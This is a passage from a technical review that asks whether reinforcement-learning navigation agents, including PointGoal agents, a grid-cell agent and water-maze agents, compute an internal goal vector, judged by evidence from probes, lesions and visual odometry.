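Wijmans and colleagues decoded collisions, floor plans, and the agent's past and future positions from its memory, but they did not decode the goal vector. The most similar quantity they decoded was the displacement from the agent's present position to an earlier one. For a position 100 steps in the past, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder that received the memory from an unrelated journey. Predictions of the agent's position 10 steps ahead also beat this baseline, but long-range predictions had larger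 relative errors than the baseline did. The memory therefore supports some displacement estimates, but mostly to places the agent has already been.

A further experiment disabled the position sensor by setting the GPS+Compass readings to zero. An agent with a transplanted memory could still often complete journeys of up to 5 metres. It had to rely on that memory and its previous actions, which suggests that an LSTM can learn to track displacement internally. However, the researchers had trained this agent separately for this task, with an extra reward for turning towards the shortest path. The return journey was easier because the agent could make progress by turning round and walking straight ahead, which requires very little tracking.

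### Estimating self-motion from images

Robots indoors rarely have exact position readings. The realistic version of the PointGoal benchmark therefore removes the GPS+Compass sensor and adds noise to the camera and the movements. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents that succeeded in 99.6% of episodes under ideal conditions succeeded in only 0.3% under these conditions.

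Partsey and colleagues identified the cause by restoring only the exact position and heading. Their agent then succeeded in 99.8% of episodes despite the noisy camera and movements. The policy evidently depends on accurate information about where the goal lies, and the earlier agents had not learned to use camera images in place of that information. Training did little to encourage this, since the sensor supplied the goal's location at every step.

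The usual remedy is visual odometry, in which a separate network estimates how far the camera moved and turned between two successive images. Zhao and colleagues combine the estimated turn and movement into a transformation Ĥ and update the estimated goal vector v̂ by

v̂(t+1) = Ĥ · v̂(t).

This is the rotation and subtraction given earlier, written as a single matrix multiplication. The method raised success on the realistic benchmark from the previous best of 64.5% to 71.7%. Partsey and colleagues then improved the odometry network by giving it the agent's action as an input, training it on up to 5 million image pairs, and averaging its estimates over mirrored and reversed pairs. Success on the benchmark rose from 71% to 94%.

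The policy in these agents receives a finished goal vector, so it does not have to track the goal from images alone. The odometry network only estimates the movement, and the matrix multiplication happens outside the policy. Partsey and colleagues trained their policy with the exact sensor and later replaced its readings with odometry estimates without retraining the policy. A probe would find the goal vector in this policy for the same reason as in the iSEE agents. The system as a whole contains a comparison, but engineers wrote it into the software.

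Researchers could also use the odometry errors to test whether the goal vector drives the agent. A heading error of 2 degrees shifts the estimated position of a goal 10 metres away by about 35 centimetres, nearly all of the 36-centimetre tolerance. If the vector does drive the agent, the agent should stop where its estimated goal vector reaches zero, even when the true goal is somewhere else. This would show that the policy closes the control loop, but not that it does the subtraction.

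Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Visual Odometry and Action Integration for PointGoal Navigation in Indoor Environment*, moved some of the tracking into a learned component. They used positions estimated by odometry to train an "action integration module", which helps the agent update its internal sense of location. A readable position in that module would show that it had learned what it was trained to do, but would be little evidence of whether an agent trained only to reach goals would develop one.

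### Agents that have to compute the vector themselves

The physical robot in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to computing the goal vector internally. Its network receives a fixed goal and noisy estimates of the robot's movement and position, but never the current goal vector. A linear output attached to the GRU learns to predict that vector as an additional training objective. To predict it accurately, the network has to combine the goal with the robot's changing position and heading, which includes a rotation that a linear output can't perform on the raw inputs.

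This makes the robot a stronger case than agents that receive the vector from a sensor. However, the robot was explicitly trained to output the goal vector, so the vector's presence doesn't mean that learning to navigate would have produced it alone. The output is also separate from the policy, which might use the same information in another form or ignore it. Janny and colleagues found that the ability to localise from images does not emerge from the reinforcement-learning objective alone, which is consistent with how PointGoal agents' performance collapses when they lose their position sensor.

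Image-goal agents receive a photograph taken at the goal instead of coordinates, and have to work out where the goal is by comparing the photograph with their current view. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, trained several such agents and attached a separate output to predict the position and orientation of the goal view relative to the agent (the relative pose). Agents whose internal representations gave better pose predictions tended to navigate better. The agents had no sensor that could supply the pose, but better vision in general might improve both pose prediction and navigation without the policy using the decoded pose.

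The same study tests more directly whether comparing the images matters. One design compresses the two images separately before combining them. Another stacks them into a single input, so the network can compare local details from the start. With the same type of convolutional network and agents that could slide along walls after a collision, the separate design succeeded in 13.8% of episodes and the stacked design in 83.2%. Both designs received the same pixels, so the difference comes from how easily the network could compare them. When agents could no longer slide along walls, the stacked design's success rate fell to 44.6%, so part of its high score had depended on an unrealistic feature of the simulator.

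Training by reward was also a poor way to teach a network to compare the two images. A larger network designed to match parts of the images succeeded in 81.7% of episodes without sliding, but only after the researchers had pre-trained its visual part on tasks such as relative pose estimation. The same network never succeeded when trained from scratch by reward. As with the robot of Janny and colleagues, a good internal estimate of the goal's direction seems to require training aimed specifically at producing it, although reward alone can produce a partial version, as it did in the smaller stacked networks.

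In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained a recurrent agent on sparse rewards in randomly generated mazes and found a linear correspondence between its neural activity and its trajectories. Perturbing the most informative dimensions of that activity sharply reduced performance. This causally links the activity to navigation, but the correspondence with whole trajectories could reflect the agent's position, its next moves or the maze's layout as easily as a vector to the goal.

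### Which inputs can support a claim of internal computation

If an agent receives the goal vector at every step, decoding that vector from its activations isn't evidence that the agent computes it internally, no matter how accurate the probe is or how much an ablation harms performance. Such experiments can still show that the policy uses the vector. The same applies to policies that receive input from an external odometry system.

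When an agent receives the goal position g and its own position p as separate inputs, probing can support the claim that it computes the goal vector internally, but how strongly depends on what the probe decodes. Decoding the allocentric vector g − p from a blind agent's memory would prove very little, because a linear probe can also decode it from the inputs. The egocentric direction also requires a rotation by the agent's heading. If a linear probe decoded that direction much better from the memory than from the inputs, the network would at least have made it easier to decode.

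Blind agents are also well suited to the shift test, because a researcher can change their position reading without changing a camera image to match. The researcher could add a fixed displacement to every position reading in one run, and subtract the same displacement from the goal in another. An agent that subtracts its position reading from the goal should choose the same actions in both runs, as long as it makes the same movements and meets the same walls. Every training episode starts with a position reading of zero, so a shifted reading would be unfamiliar from the first step, and matching behaviour would therefore be more informative than a mismatch. To find an internal comparator, the researcher would then look for activity that also matches across the two runs, and edit it to see whether the agent turns as predicted.

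An agent that receives its goal once and estimates its own movement from images could provide the strongest evidence of a goal vector computed inside the agent, provided that the trained network performs both the odometry and the vector update. No sensor or external program would then have done the subtraction. Such an agent is hard to obtain because the systems that succeed at this task have mostly relied on separately trained odometry or on an objective that directly trains the network to predict the goal vector.

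## How the grid-cell agent compares its current place with a remembered goal

The agent of Banino and colleagues explores until it finds the goal. From then on, its control network receives a code for the agent's present place and a copy of the code that was active when the agent was last at the goal. The agent never receives the goal's coordinates or the direction to it, so to head straight back it has to work out a direction from these two codes. Both codes resemble the activity of grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly spaced places.

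### Displacement from a grid code

A grid cell fires whenever the animal stands on any point of a hexagonal lattice that covers the floor, so a single cell leaves the animal's position highly ambiguous. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews how the brain resolves this ambiguity. Grid cells form groups called modules, and the cells in a module share the same lattice, shifted by a different amount for each cell. A rodent has only a handful of modules, each with its own lattice. Together, the cells in a module give the animal's phase, meaning its position within one period of the lattice, but not which period it is in, just as a clock's minute hand gives the time within the hour but not the hour.

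Take a corridor and two modules, with spacings of 3 and 4 metres. The phase in each module is the remainder after dividing the position by the spacing. Position 5 has phases (2, 1), and a goal at position 9 has phases (0, 1). Subtracting the agent's phases from the goal's, and wrapping each result round its own module, gives

(0 − 2) mod 3 = 1, (1 − 1) mod 4 = 0.

The displacement must therefore leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4. The only such number from 0 to 11 is 4, and the goal is in fact 4 metres ahead. The pairs of phases repeat every 12 metres, so a displacement of −8 metres also fits. The answer is unique only if the agent can assume the goal lies within some 12-metre range, for example between 6 metres behind it and 5 metres ahead.

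The same phase differences correspond to the same displacement everywhere. An agent at position 6 with a goal at 10 has phases (0, 2) and (1, 2), and the differences are again (1, 0). A network that has learned to move 4 metres forward in response to (1, 0) can do so from any starting point. The phase differences also meet three of the comparator tests by construction. They change when either position changes, they are (0, 0) at every goal, and shifting the agent forward has the same effect on them as shifting the goal back. Whether they drive action depends on the network that receives them.

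Small errors can have large effects with this method. If the first phase difference comes out as 2 instead of 1, the pair (2, 0) fits a displacement of 8, or equivalently −4, which sends the agent the wrong way.

In *REMI*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler way to combine the modules. The agent converts each module's phase difference into the shortest displacement that fits it, moves by the average of these displacements, then repeats this from its new position. Modules with small spacings may give the wrong direction at first, but those with large spacings outweigh them. The following example uses spacings of 3, 8, 22 and 60 metres and a goal 10 metres ahead.

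| Distance left | Spacing 3 | Spacing 8 | Spacing 22 | Spacing 60 | Average (next move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 5.75 |
| 4.25 | 1.25 | −3.75 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 1.5 |
| 2.75 | −0.25 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Averaging works only if enough modules are large. Without the 60-metre module, an agent about 4.67 metres from the goal gets estimates of −1.33, −3.33 and 4.67, which cancel out, so it stops short. Wang and colleagues' condition for one dimension allows this case, so it seems slightly too weak. When spacings grow by a factor of about 2.7, as they do here, averaging works if two modules have spacings more than twice the distance to the goal.

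Wang and colleagues also trained a recurrent planning network that receives the current and goal grid codes and outputs speeds and directions. After training on goals reachable within 1 second, it planned routes to goals 10 and 20 seconds away. Even a planner trained on 128 fixed pairs of start and goal could reach goals 10 seconds away, which it could not have done by memorising the pairs. A network can therefore learn a general way to steer from two grid codes. However, the planner was trained to reduce the difference between the two codes, so the researchers chose the comparison in advance. They also trained the grid units directly on simulated grid-cell activity.

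### Two networks and two codes

Banino and colleagues trained their agent to navigate using reward, without instructing it to reduce the difference between the codes for its current place and its remembered goal. One of the agent's two recurrent networks tracks its position, and the other controls its actions.

The tracking network, or grid network, is an LSTM of 128 units that receives the agent's velocity. A linear layer passes the LSTM's output to units that learn to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each active around one spot, and head-direction cells, each active when the agent faces a particular direction. During training, dropout silences a random half of the linear layer at every step.

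Banino and colleagues first trained this network by itself on simulated rat trajectories in a 2.2-metre arena. After 15 seconds of movement, its position estimate was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 centimetres for an untrained network. In the linear layer, 129 of the 512 units had significantly hexagonal firing maps. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 centimetres, so the layer seemed to have several modules, as the brain does.

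The version inside the agent has a linear layer of 256 units, of which 21.4% were grid-like. It receives noisy velocity readings and, on about 5% of steps, place estimates from a vision network. These estimates allow it to find its position again after the simulator moves the agent. The activity of the whole linear layer is called the current grid code, although the layer also contains units that respond to heading, walls or irregular sets of places.

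The second network, the policy LSTM, is the memory described earlier that feeds both the policy and the value head. At each step it receives features of the camera image, the last reward, the last action, the current grid code and the goal grid code. The goal grid code is the linear layer's activity from the agent's last visit to the goal, or all zeros if the agent hasn't found the goal yet.

The designers supplied both the current code and the goal code. They built the memory that stores the goal code, chose when to store it, and delivered it in the same format as the current code. Reward did not influence the grid code, because the policy LSTM's learning signals did not reach the grid network. The policy LSTM only had to learn to turn the two codes into actions. Success would show that reward can teach a network to compare a current value with a reference, but not that a network will create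 its own reference.

Even so, the comparison is not trivial. Subtracting one unit's activity from another's does not subtract their phases, because a grid unit's activity rises and falls as the agent moves. For phases g and p, expressed as angles, the cosine of the difference is

cos(g − p) = cos g · cos p + sin g · sin p.

This requires products of signals from the two codes, which a weighted sum can't provide. An LSTM can multiply signals through its gates, so the policy LSTM could compute these products. Alternatively, it could recover approximate coordinates from each code and subtract them.

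### Replacing and withholding the goal code

Banino and colleagues give four lines of evidence that the agent navigates by computing a vector from the two codes. All four come from the square arena, where an episode lasts 90 seconds and each arrival at the goal earns 10 points. The intact agent averaged 289 points, or about 29 arrivals.

In the fake-goal experiment, Banino and colleagues froze the weights of a trained agent and let it reach the goal six times. They then replaced its goal code with the grid code recorded at a random place the agent had visited. The agent went to that place and circled it. This is the strongest evidence of the four that the goal code works as a reference signal, because only the goal code changed and the agent's destination changed with it. The circling is also consistent with the agent acting on an error, since leaving the spot would create a new error that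 brings the agent back. They show example trajectories but give no success rate.

The second line of evidence comes from an agent trained without the goal code as an input to its policy LSTM. It averaged 123.2 points, barely more than the 112.1 of a baseline agent with neither grid code nor place code. The agent without the goal code still had its current grid code and a recurrent memory, so in principle it could have learned to remember the goal's code. Its low score suggests that it did not learn to do this well, and that the stored goal code supplied by the designers was essential.

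Neither experiment shows how the policy LSTM uses the goal code, because an agent using a large lookup table would also go to the fake goal and would fail without a goal code.

### Decoding distance and direction

The third line of evidence comes from probes. Banino and colleagues recorded the policy LSTM in 200 episodes, starting when the simulator moved the agent after it first reached the goal. They allowed eight steps for the agent to locate itself, then sampled the LSTM's activity at four points over the next 12 steps. A goal vector should be most useful at this stage, because the agent has information about the goal's location but hasn't had time to learn a route from its new position.

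The probes were the ridge regressions (penalised linear regressions) described earlier. Banino and colleagues trained them on later steps of the episodes and tested them on the early ones. A probe could therefore score well only if the relation it learned held throughout the journey, so a good score is more convincing than one from a probe fitted to the early steps alone.

A place-cell agent served as the comparison. Its policy LSTM received simulated place-cell and head-direction activity for its current and goal positions. The correlation between decoded and true distance to the goal was 0.17 higher in the grid-cell agent (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.24). For allocentric direction, the difference was 0.22 (0.18 to 0.26). The place-cell agent received exact information about both positions, while the grid-cell agent had to estimate its own, so the grid-cell agent's advantage can't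 be due to more accurate inputs. The grid code apparently made the goal vector easier for the policy LSTM to extract.

The gaps were larger in a multi-room maze, at 0.44 for distance and 0.52 for direction. However, the grid-cell agent navigated better than the place-cell agent in both settings, scoring 289 against 238 in the arena and 346.5 against 258.8 in the maze. An agent that navigates well may have a clearer distance signal just because it predicts reward more accurately.

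The comparison with a place-cell agent also can't replace the baselines described earlier. Banino and colleagues don't report probing an untrained policy LSTM or the two input codes alone, so the probe may have done part of the subtraction itself. This is a concern even for direction, because a linear probe that recovers the east and north displacements already approximates the sine and cosine of the angle well.

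Banino and colleagues correlated each episode's decoding error with how accurately the agent homed in on the goal over the next few steps. They report a correlation of 0.22 for both distance and direction, but the confidence intervals, −0.32 to −0.09 and −0.38 to −0.15, are entirely negative. The correlations are therefore probably −0.22, meaning that larger decoding errors went with less accurate homing.

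A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in homing accuracy. It may also come from the common cause mentioned earlier, an error in the agent's estimate of its own position. It reflects only the size of the errors, not whether the agent veers to the same side as the decoded direction.

### Silencing the most grid-like units

The fourth line of evidence tests whether the grid-like units in particular matter. In the goal code, Banino and colleagues silenced the 25% of units with the highest grid scores, which measure how hexagonal a unit's firing map is. The agent then averaged 126.1 points over 100 episodes, compared with 152.5 when they silenced a random 25%. It scored 151.7 when they silenced the same number of units that fired in several irregular patches. Distance also became harder to decode, with a correlation of 0.38 after they silenced the grid-like units and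 0.45 after they silenced the random ones.

The difference of 26 points is fairly small, equivalent to between two and three arrivals per episode. Both lesioned agents scored far below the standard agent's 289. This suggests that most of the drop came from losing a quarter of the goal code, regardless of which quarter, although the lesioned agent was also trained differently. Banino and colleagues silenced a random 20% of its goal code during training, choosing a new set of units every 100 steps, so that it would not fail completely when they silenced units in the test. They do not report its score with the full goal code, so the total effect of either lesion is unknown.

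Banino and colleagues argue that the grid lesion had a relatively mild effect because the network could learn during this training to cope with missing units. That is plausible, so the experiment may understate how much an ordinary agent depends on grid-like units. But the training does not explain why the grid-like units mattered more than the others, which is the result that supports the hypothesis.

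The two lesions also differed in more than the grid scores of the units they removed. The random lesion spared units strongly tuned to heading, whereas the grid lesion selected units by grid score alone, and some grid-like units are also tuned to heading. Grid-like units may also carry more information about position than patchy units for reasons unrelated to their regular spacing. The lesion result is therefore moderate evidence that the agent relies on grid-like units, but weak evidence that it subtracts their phases.

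### Which comparator tests the agent passes

The fake-goal experiment shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the goal code. Its behaviour also depends on its position, since it sets off in a suitable direction from each new starting point. But moving the agent changes its camera image as well as its grid code, and the image reaches the policy LSTM directly. Banino and colleagues never changed the current grid code alone, so they tested only half of the requirement that the signal respond to both the current position and the goal position.

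The shift test needs the same intervention, and nobody has reported running it on the grid-cell agent. In the corridor example, the researcher would replace the code for position 5 with the code for position 6 in one run, and the code for goal 9 with the code for goal 8 in another. Both edits give phase differences of (0, 3), which correspond to a displacement of 3 metres, so the agent should respond to both in the same way if the policy LSTM subtracts.

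They also did not check whether the activity that carries the goal vector reaches the same state at every goal. Circling the fake goal is consistent with an error near zero, but an agent could circle for other reasons, such as searching for a goal it expects nearby. They did not edit the decoded vector inside the policy LSTM either, which the drive test requires. The fake goal code changes the reference before any comparison takes place, so it shows that the reference drives behaviour but not which internal signal carries its influence.

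The remaining alternative to subtraction is a large lookup table of place and goal combinations. This is a serious possibility in the square arena, because the place-cell targets stayed fixed throughout training while the goal moved in every episode. Over a billion training steps, the agent would have encountered a very wide range of these combinations, so success on familiar ones is weak evidence of subtraction.

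Banino and colleagues trained agents in a maze where the corridors on the shortest routes to the goals stayed closed at both ends, so the agents could neither enter them nor see inside. When the researchers opened these corridors after training, the grid-cell agent took the shortcut, while the place-cell agent kept to the longer route it had learned. In another test, agents trained in mazes 2.7 metres square had to navigate mazes of 2.7 by 4.25 metres without further training. The grid-cell agent averaged 366.5 points, the baseline agent 219.4 and the place-cell agent 175.7.

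A table of familiar places has no entries for the inside of a closed corridor or for ground beyond the training area, so these results suggest that the agent has a general way of relating the two codes and doesn't rely on memorisation alone. They don't show that it subtracts one code from the other, because a network may extend its learned responses smoothly to new codes. The place-cell agent's failures suggest that this is easier with a grid code, as expected if equal displacements produce equal phase differences.

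### The dispute over emergent grid cells

Banino and colleagues presented the grid-like units as a natural result of training a network to track position. They retrained the grid network 100 times from different starting weights and found grid-like units every time, on average in 23% of the linear layer. But they reported that these units did not appear without regularisation such as dropout, so even in the original experiments the task alone was not enough to produce them.

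In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete generalised this criticism in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position, varying the architecture, the optimiser and the format of the position output. Most networks learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a single unit passing the threshold was enough for a network to count as a possible success.

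Whether grids formed depended most on what the network was trained to output. Networks trained to output plain coordinates or Gaussian place cells, whose activity falls off smoothly around one spot, did not develop grids. Grids appeared when each target cell also had a surrounding ring of inhibition, in a specific form called a difference of softmaxes. Real place cells show no such ring. The width of the target cells also determined the grid spacing, and networks almost always developed just one module. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that researchers had built the known answer into the training targets.

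Sorscher, Mel and colleagues take the opposite position in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They argue that networks trained to track position develop hexagonal grids if their units cannot have negative activity, and they explain the hexagons with the mathematics of pattern formation. However, they do not defend the units of Banino and colleagues. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, earlier work by Sorscher's group had found the hexagonal patterns in those units indistinguishable from smoothed random noise. Smoothing noise produces blobs of similar size, and some random arrangements of them look hexagonal.

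Sorscher and colleagues also replied directly to the 2022 criticism, and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) quote and answer that reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By their account, Sorscher and colleagues argued that the criticism amounted to a charge of undisclosed fine-tuning, that their theory already covered the reported failures, and that Gaussian targets could, with the right settings, produce grids. Sorscher and colleagues released new code to demonstrate this last point.

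Schaeffer and colleagues found that the new code produced square lattices instead of hexagonal ones, and that its architecture resembled that of Banino and colleagues, including a dense layer with 50% dropout. When they reduced the dropout, or changed the learning rate or the optimiser, the lattices disappeared but the network still tracked its position. They also disputed how robust the grids were. The reply had varied the width of the target cells only from 11 to 13 centimetres, but when the width was varied from 8 to 20 centimetres, the grids disappeared at some widths. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, a related workshop paper by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), suggests that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

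Later work supports the criticism that tracking position and developing grids are separable. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) removed the velocity input from a network, and grid cells still emerged even though the network could no longer track its position from movement. With Gaussian place-cell targets, the same type of network tracked position equally well but lost its hexagonal patterns. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports periodic units in networks trained from every random seed, so grids can emerge reliably within one design. But hiding more of the input during training prevented the grids from forming, and one change to the architecture eliminated all units that met the standard criterion for grid cells but left place cells.

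The review by Dorrell and Whittington takes a middle position. They accept that grid cells emerge robustly when a network has to track position, encode it precisely and keep its activity low and non-negative. They do not consider the need for particular settings fatal, since the brain could use those settings, but they see the unrealistic place-cell targets as a more serious problem. They also describe standard recurrent networks that can track position without their grid cells, apparently by using other units that fire in parallel bands across the floor. Grid units may therefore appear in a network without doing the position tracking that is thought to produce them.

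Tracking position does not by itself produce grid cells, so the critics have the better case on that narrow question. The grid-like units of Banino and colleagues depended on dropout. Sorscher and colleagues may still be right that suitable constraints explain hexagonal grids, but that is a different claim from the one made for the agent.

### Why the comparator question survives

The policy LSTM receives the same two codes whether the grid-like units emerged from the task or from the designers' choices. The fake-goal experiment is equally good evidence either way, because it replaces the whole goal code and does not depend on where its patterns came from. The designers had already supplied the reference and the current value. If they had also supplied the code's format, the policy LSTM would still have had to learn the comparison.

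The claim that the units resemble smoothed noise is the more serious challenge, because it affects how the agent could compare its current place with the goal. In a true grid module, all cells share one lattice, so a given displacement changes the phase by the same amount everywhere. This isn't true of cells with irregular firing patches. Dorrell and Whittington explain that a network using such cells can still update its position, but has to learn separately how each movement changes each combination of active cells. To compare two irregular codes, the network would similarly have to learn many particular combinations, or convert each code into coordinates before subtracting.

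If the critics are right about the units, phase subtraction probably doesn't explain the agent's success, but subtraction of recovered coordinates still might. Researchers could distinguish the two by shifting the goal's position by one full period of one module and editing only the other modules' activity to match. If the agent subtracts phases, editing those modules alone should redirect it. Researchers would first have to show that the agent's units form modules with shared lattices, which the clustering of the units' spacings suggests but does not establish.

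## Agents that reach goals without a readable displacement signal

Researchers have found no goal vector in several agents that reach their goals, so reliably reaching a goal does not show that an agent contains one. Some of these agents seem to steer towards an object in view. Others have learned which way to turn for each view, without any separate record of where the goal lies.

### Steering towards a visible target

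In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) trained a student network to imitate the internal code of a teacher network. The teacher first learned, through reinforcement learning, to drive a simulated two-wheeled robot to objects in a room. Its inputs included the goal's position relative to the robot, the sine and cosine of the angle to the goal, and the positions of obstacles, but no images. The researchers then froze the teacher and trained the student to produce the teacher's code, a layer of 256 numbers, from a camera image and an instruction such as "Navigate to the chair". The teacher's frozen output layers can turn either network's code into wheel speeds.

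They fitted linear probes to both codes, using 53,556 states from 215 episodes. On the teacher's code, the probes for the goal's relative position and distance reached an R² of 1.000, meaning they explained all the variance. The average error in the goal's direction was 0.03 degrees. This accuracy is unsurprising because the teacher received the relative position and direction as inputs, much as the iSEE agents did. On the student's code, the R² for relative position and distance was near zero.

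The student still navigated well, succeeding in 90.4% of episodes in the training room, compared with 97.7% for the teacher. It succeeded in 80.5% of episodes in a new room with unfamiliar objects, and in 70.7% of 82 trials on a physical robot. The task is fairly forgiving, since the target is in view and the robot only has to get near it (within 1.5 metres in the teacher's training) while roughly facing it.

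When the researchers passed both codes through the frozen output layers, the resulting actions steered to the same side in 84.3% of held-out states. If left and right turns were equally common, guessing would match the side 50% of the time, but the paper doesn't report how common each was. The wheel speeds agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.56 for the left wheel and 0.60 for the right.

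A rough copy of the teacher's code can work because the output layers tolerate large errors. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the code left the teacher's success rate at 100%, and tripling the noise reduced it to 75.5%. The robot also takes a new image at every step, so it can correct a bad turn at the next step. Part of the student's training compared its actions with the teacher's, which favours codes that produce the right turn even if they don't reproduce the geometry.

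The robot probably navigates by cue-following, turning towards the object in the image that is specified in the instruction. This requires knowing which side the object appears on, but not its distance, and the robot doesn't need a record of its own position or the object's. The student processes one image at a time, so it can't carry a goal vector forward once the target leaves its view.

### How the task and the actions shape the code

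The grid-cell agent and the PointGoal agents each had one task and one set of actions. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) varied both in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*. Their agents had no memory and saw the arena through a simulated camera. In the "aiming" task, a red cylinder marked the goal and moved with it to a new place every 10 trials. In the "guidance" task, the goal was unmarked but never moved, and the agents could use the coloured walls as landmarks.

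Some agents had allocentric actions, such as moving in one of six fixed compass directions, while others had egocentric actions: moving forward or turning 60 degrees left or right. The agents learned both tasks with either set of actions. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng classified each of the 50 units in the layer before the output. A place-like unit is active in one part of the arena whichever way the agent faces. An egocentric vector unit is active when the cue is at a particular distance and angle from the agent.

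| Task | Allocentric actions | Egocentric actions |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance (fixed, unmarked goal) | Place-like units | No place-like units, and vector units did not persist |
| Aiming (moving, visible goal) | Few place-like units, and far fewer vector units than with egocentric actions | Mostly egocentric vector units |

The agent that learned guidance with egocentric actions is the clearest counterexample. It reached an invisible goal almost as well as the agent with place-like units, but had neither of the expected codes. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest it memorised sequences of actions triggered by particular views.

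They checked for memorisation by training agents from 80% of possible starting points and testing them from the rest. Guidance agents with egocentric actions did worse from new starting points than those with allocentric actions, and the gap widened as the arena grew from 2.75 to 5.5 metres across. An agent with an accurate goal vector should have no special difficulty with new starting points, so the result supports memorisation.

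Even where vector units appeared, there was little evidence that they had a special role. In the aiming task, adding noise to any single unit badly damaged performance, so the vector units were important, but no more so than units that responded to particular views or headings.

### Turning when the view looks right

In *Visuospatial Navigation Without Distance, Prediction, Integration, or Maps* (2025), Govoni and Romanczuk built agents that had very little capacity for a map. Their main networks had fewer than 300 parameters and no memory. Each agent looked along eight rays spread across 144 degrees, and could detect only which of the four walls each ray met. The agents had to find a fixed, invisible circular patch in a square arena. The researchers trained the networks with an evolutionary method that favoured early arrival and, for agents that had not yet arrived, a short remaining distance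 to the patch. The networks never received this distance as an input.

The agents used two main strategies to reach the patch. Some travelled straight until two neighbouring corners appeared at particular positions in their field of view, then turned sharply. The places where the corners appear at those positions form a curved line across the arena, so an agent can follow a route of straight segments by turning each time it crosses such a line. Other agents kept looping, and each loop brought them closer to the patch on average. Noise in the visual angles disrupted the first strategy but not the second.

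Both strategies map views to actions. The network has no reference signal for the goal's position, because the goal never changes and its location is built into the learned turning rules. If someone moved the patch, the agent would have no input indicating the move.

The agents took direct routes only when the researchers added the distance to each visible wall to the input. A direct route is therefore somewhat better evidence of a goal vector than just reaching the goal, but it is not conclusive, because a network with richer input could learn a more precise turn for every view without computing a vector.

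Agents can also keep following learned routes after the goal has moved. The agent in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) tended to visit prominent landmarks and join habitual paths from different starting points, even after the reward had moved. With richer visual input, a comparison agent with an LSTM had fewer shared paths and behaved more as if it were searching for the goal by sight.

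### Heading for a fixed corner

The Morris water maze is a standard test in which a rodent has to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained recurrent agents in a simulated square version. The agents sensed the colour and distance of the walls along 12 sight lines, and the platform was always in the south-east corner.

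Many agents learned to circle the arena. The platform was a fixed distance from the walls, so an agent that circled at that distance would eventually run into it. Others tried the nearest corner first and corrected their course if the platform wasn't there. Neither strategy needs a goal vector at the start. When all four walls looked alike, the agent had to visit the corners in turn because it couldn't tell which one held the platform.

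Some agents went straight to the platform. When the only landmark was a poster on the north wall, the agents that did this most often tended to have units that responded strongly to the direction the agent was facing. Direct navigation was less closely related to how strongly units responded to location. Liu and Borisyuk point out that heading south-east is a large part of the solution when the platform never moves. The features may therefore be specific to this policy and useless for a goal elsewhere. The evidence is only a correlation across agents, with no test of what happens when the units are disturbed.

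Liu and Borisyuk also trained some agents to predict their straight-line distance to the platform as an extra task. This did not significantly improve navigation, whereas training agents to name the quadrant they were in or the wall they faced improved the final policy. The result suggests that the agents' navigation was not limited by the lack of a distance signal. This evidence is weak, because the distance predictions stopped improving early in training, and Liu and Borisyuk suspect that most of the numerical tasks were too hard to be useful.

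### Features organised by target

*Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space* (Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues, 2019) analyses a network that Yuke Zhu and colleagues built in 2017 to navigate to the place shown in a photograph. The network receives the current view and the target view, converts each into a vector of 512 numbers, and combines the two vectors. The agent moves in half-metre steps and turns by 90 degrees.

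Muryy and colleagues examined the combined vectors for every pairing of view and target. In a two-dimensional plot that keeps similar vectors close together, the vectors grouped mainly by target, then by camera direction, and less by location. In the bathroom scene, the distance between two vectors correlated at only 0.09 with the distance between the agent's two locations. For pairs with the same target and viewing direction, the correlation rose to 0.67.

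The low overall correlation says little about whether the network contains a goal vector. An agent that stands in one spot facing north has the goal vector "three ahead" for a goal to the north and "three behind" for a goal to the south. These vectors are 6 metres apart although the agent hasn't moved. For one goal g and one heading θ, however, the difference between the egocentric goal vectors at positions p₁ and p₂ is

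R(−θ)(g − p₁) − R(−θ)(g − p₂) = R(−θ)(p₂ − p₁),

and its length is exactly the distance between the two places. A network that stored only egocentric goal vectors would therefore also show a much higher correlation for pairs with the same target and heading.

The grouping by target is better evidence against a pure goal-vector code. Such a code would produce the same activity 2 metres in front of any target, so the groups should overlap heavily in a small room. But only two targets were mixed together, and their photographs looked alike. The activity seems to encode which target the agent is looking for, whether or not it also encodes displacement.

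Such features could support a policy without a goal vector. The bathroom has 45 camera locations, four viewing directions and five targets, which makes 900 combinations. A network could learn a suitable action for each one, as in the lookup table described earlier. But Muryy and colleagues did not test whether the vectors group by action, so this mechanism is only a plausible interpretation.

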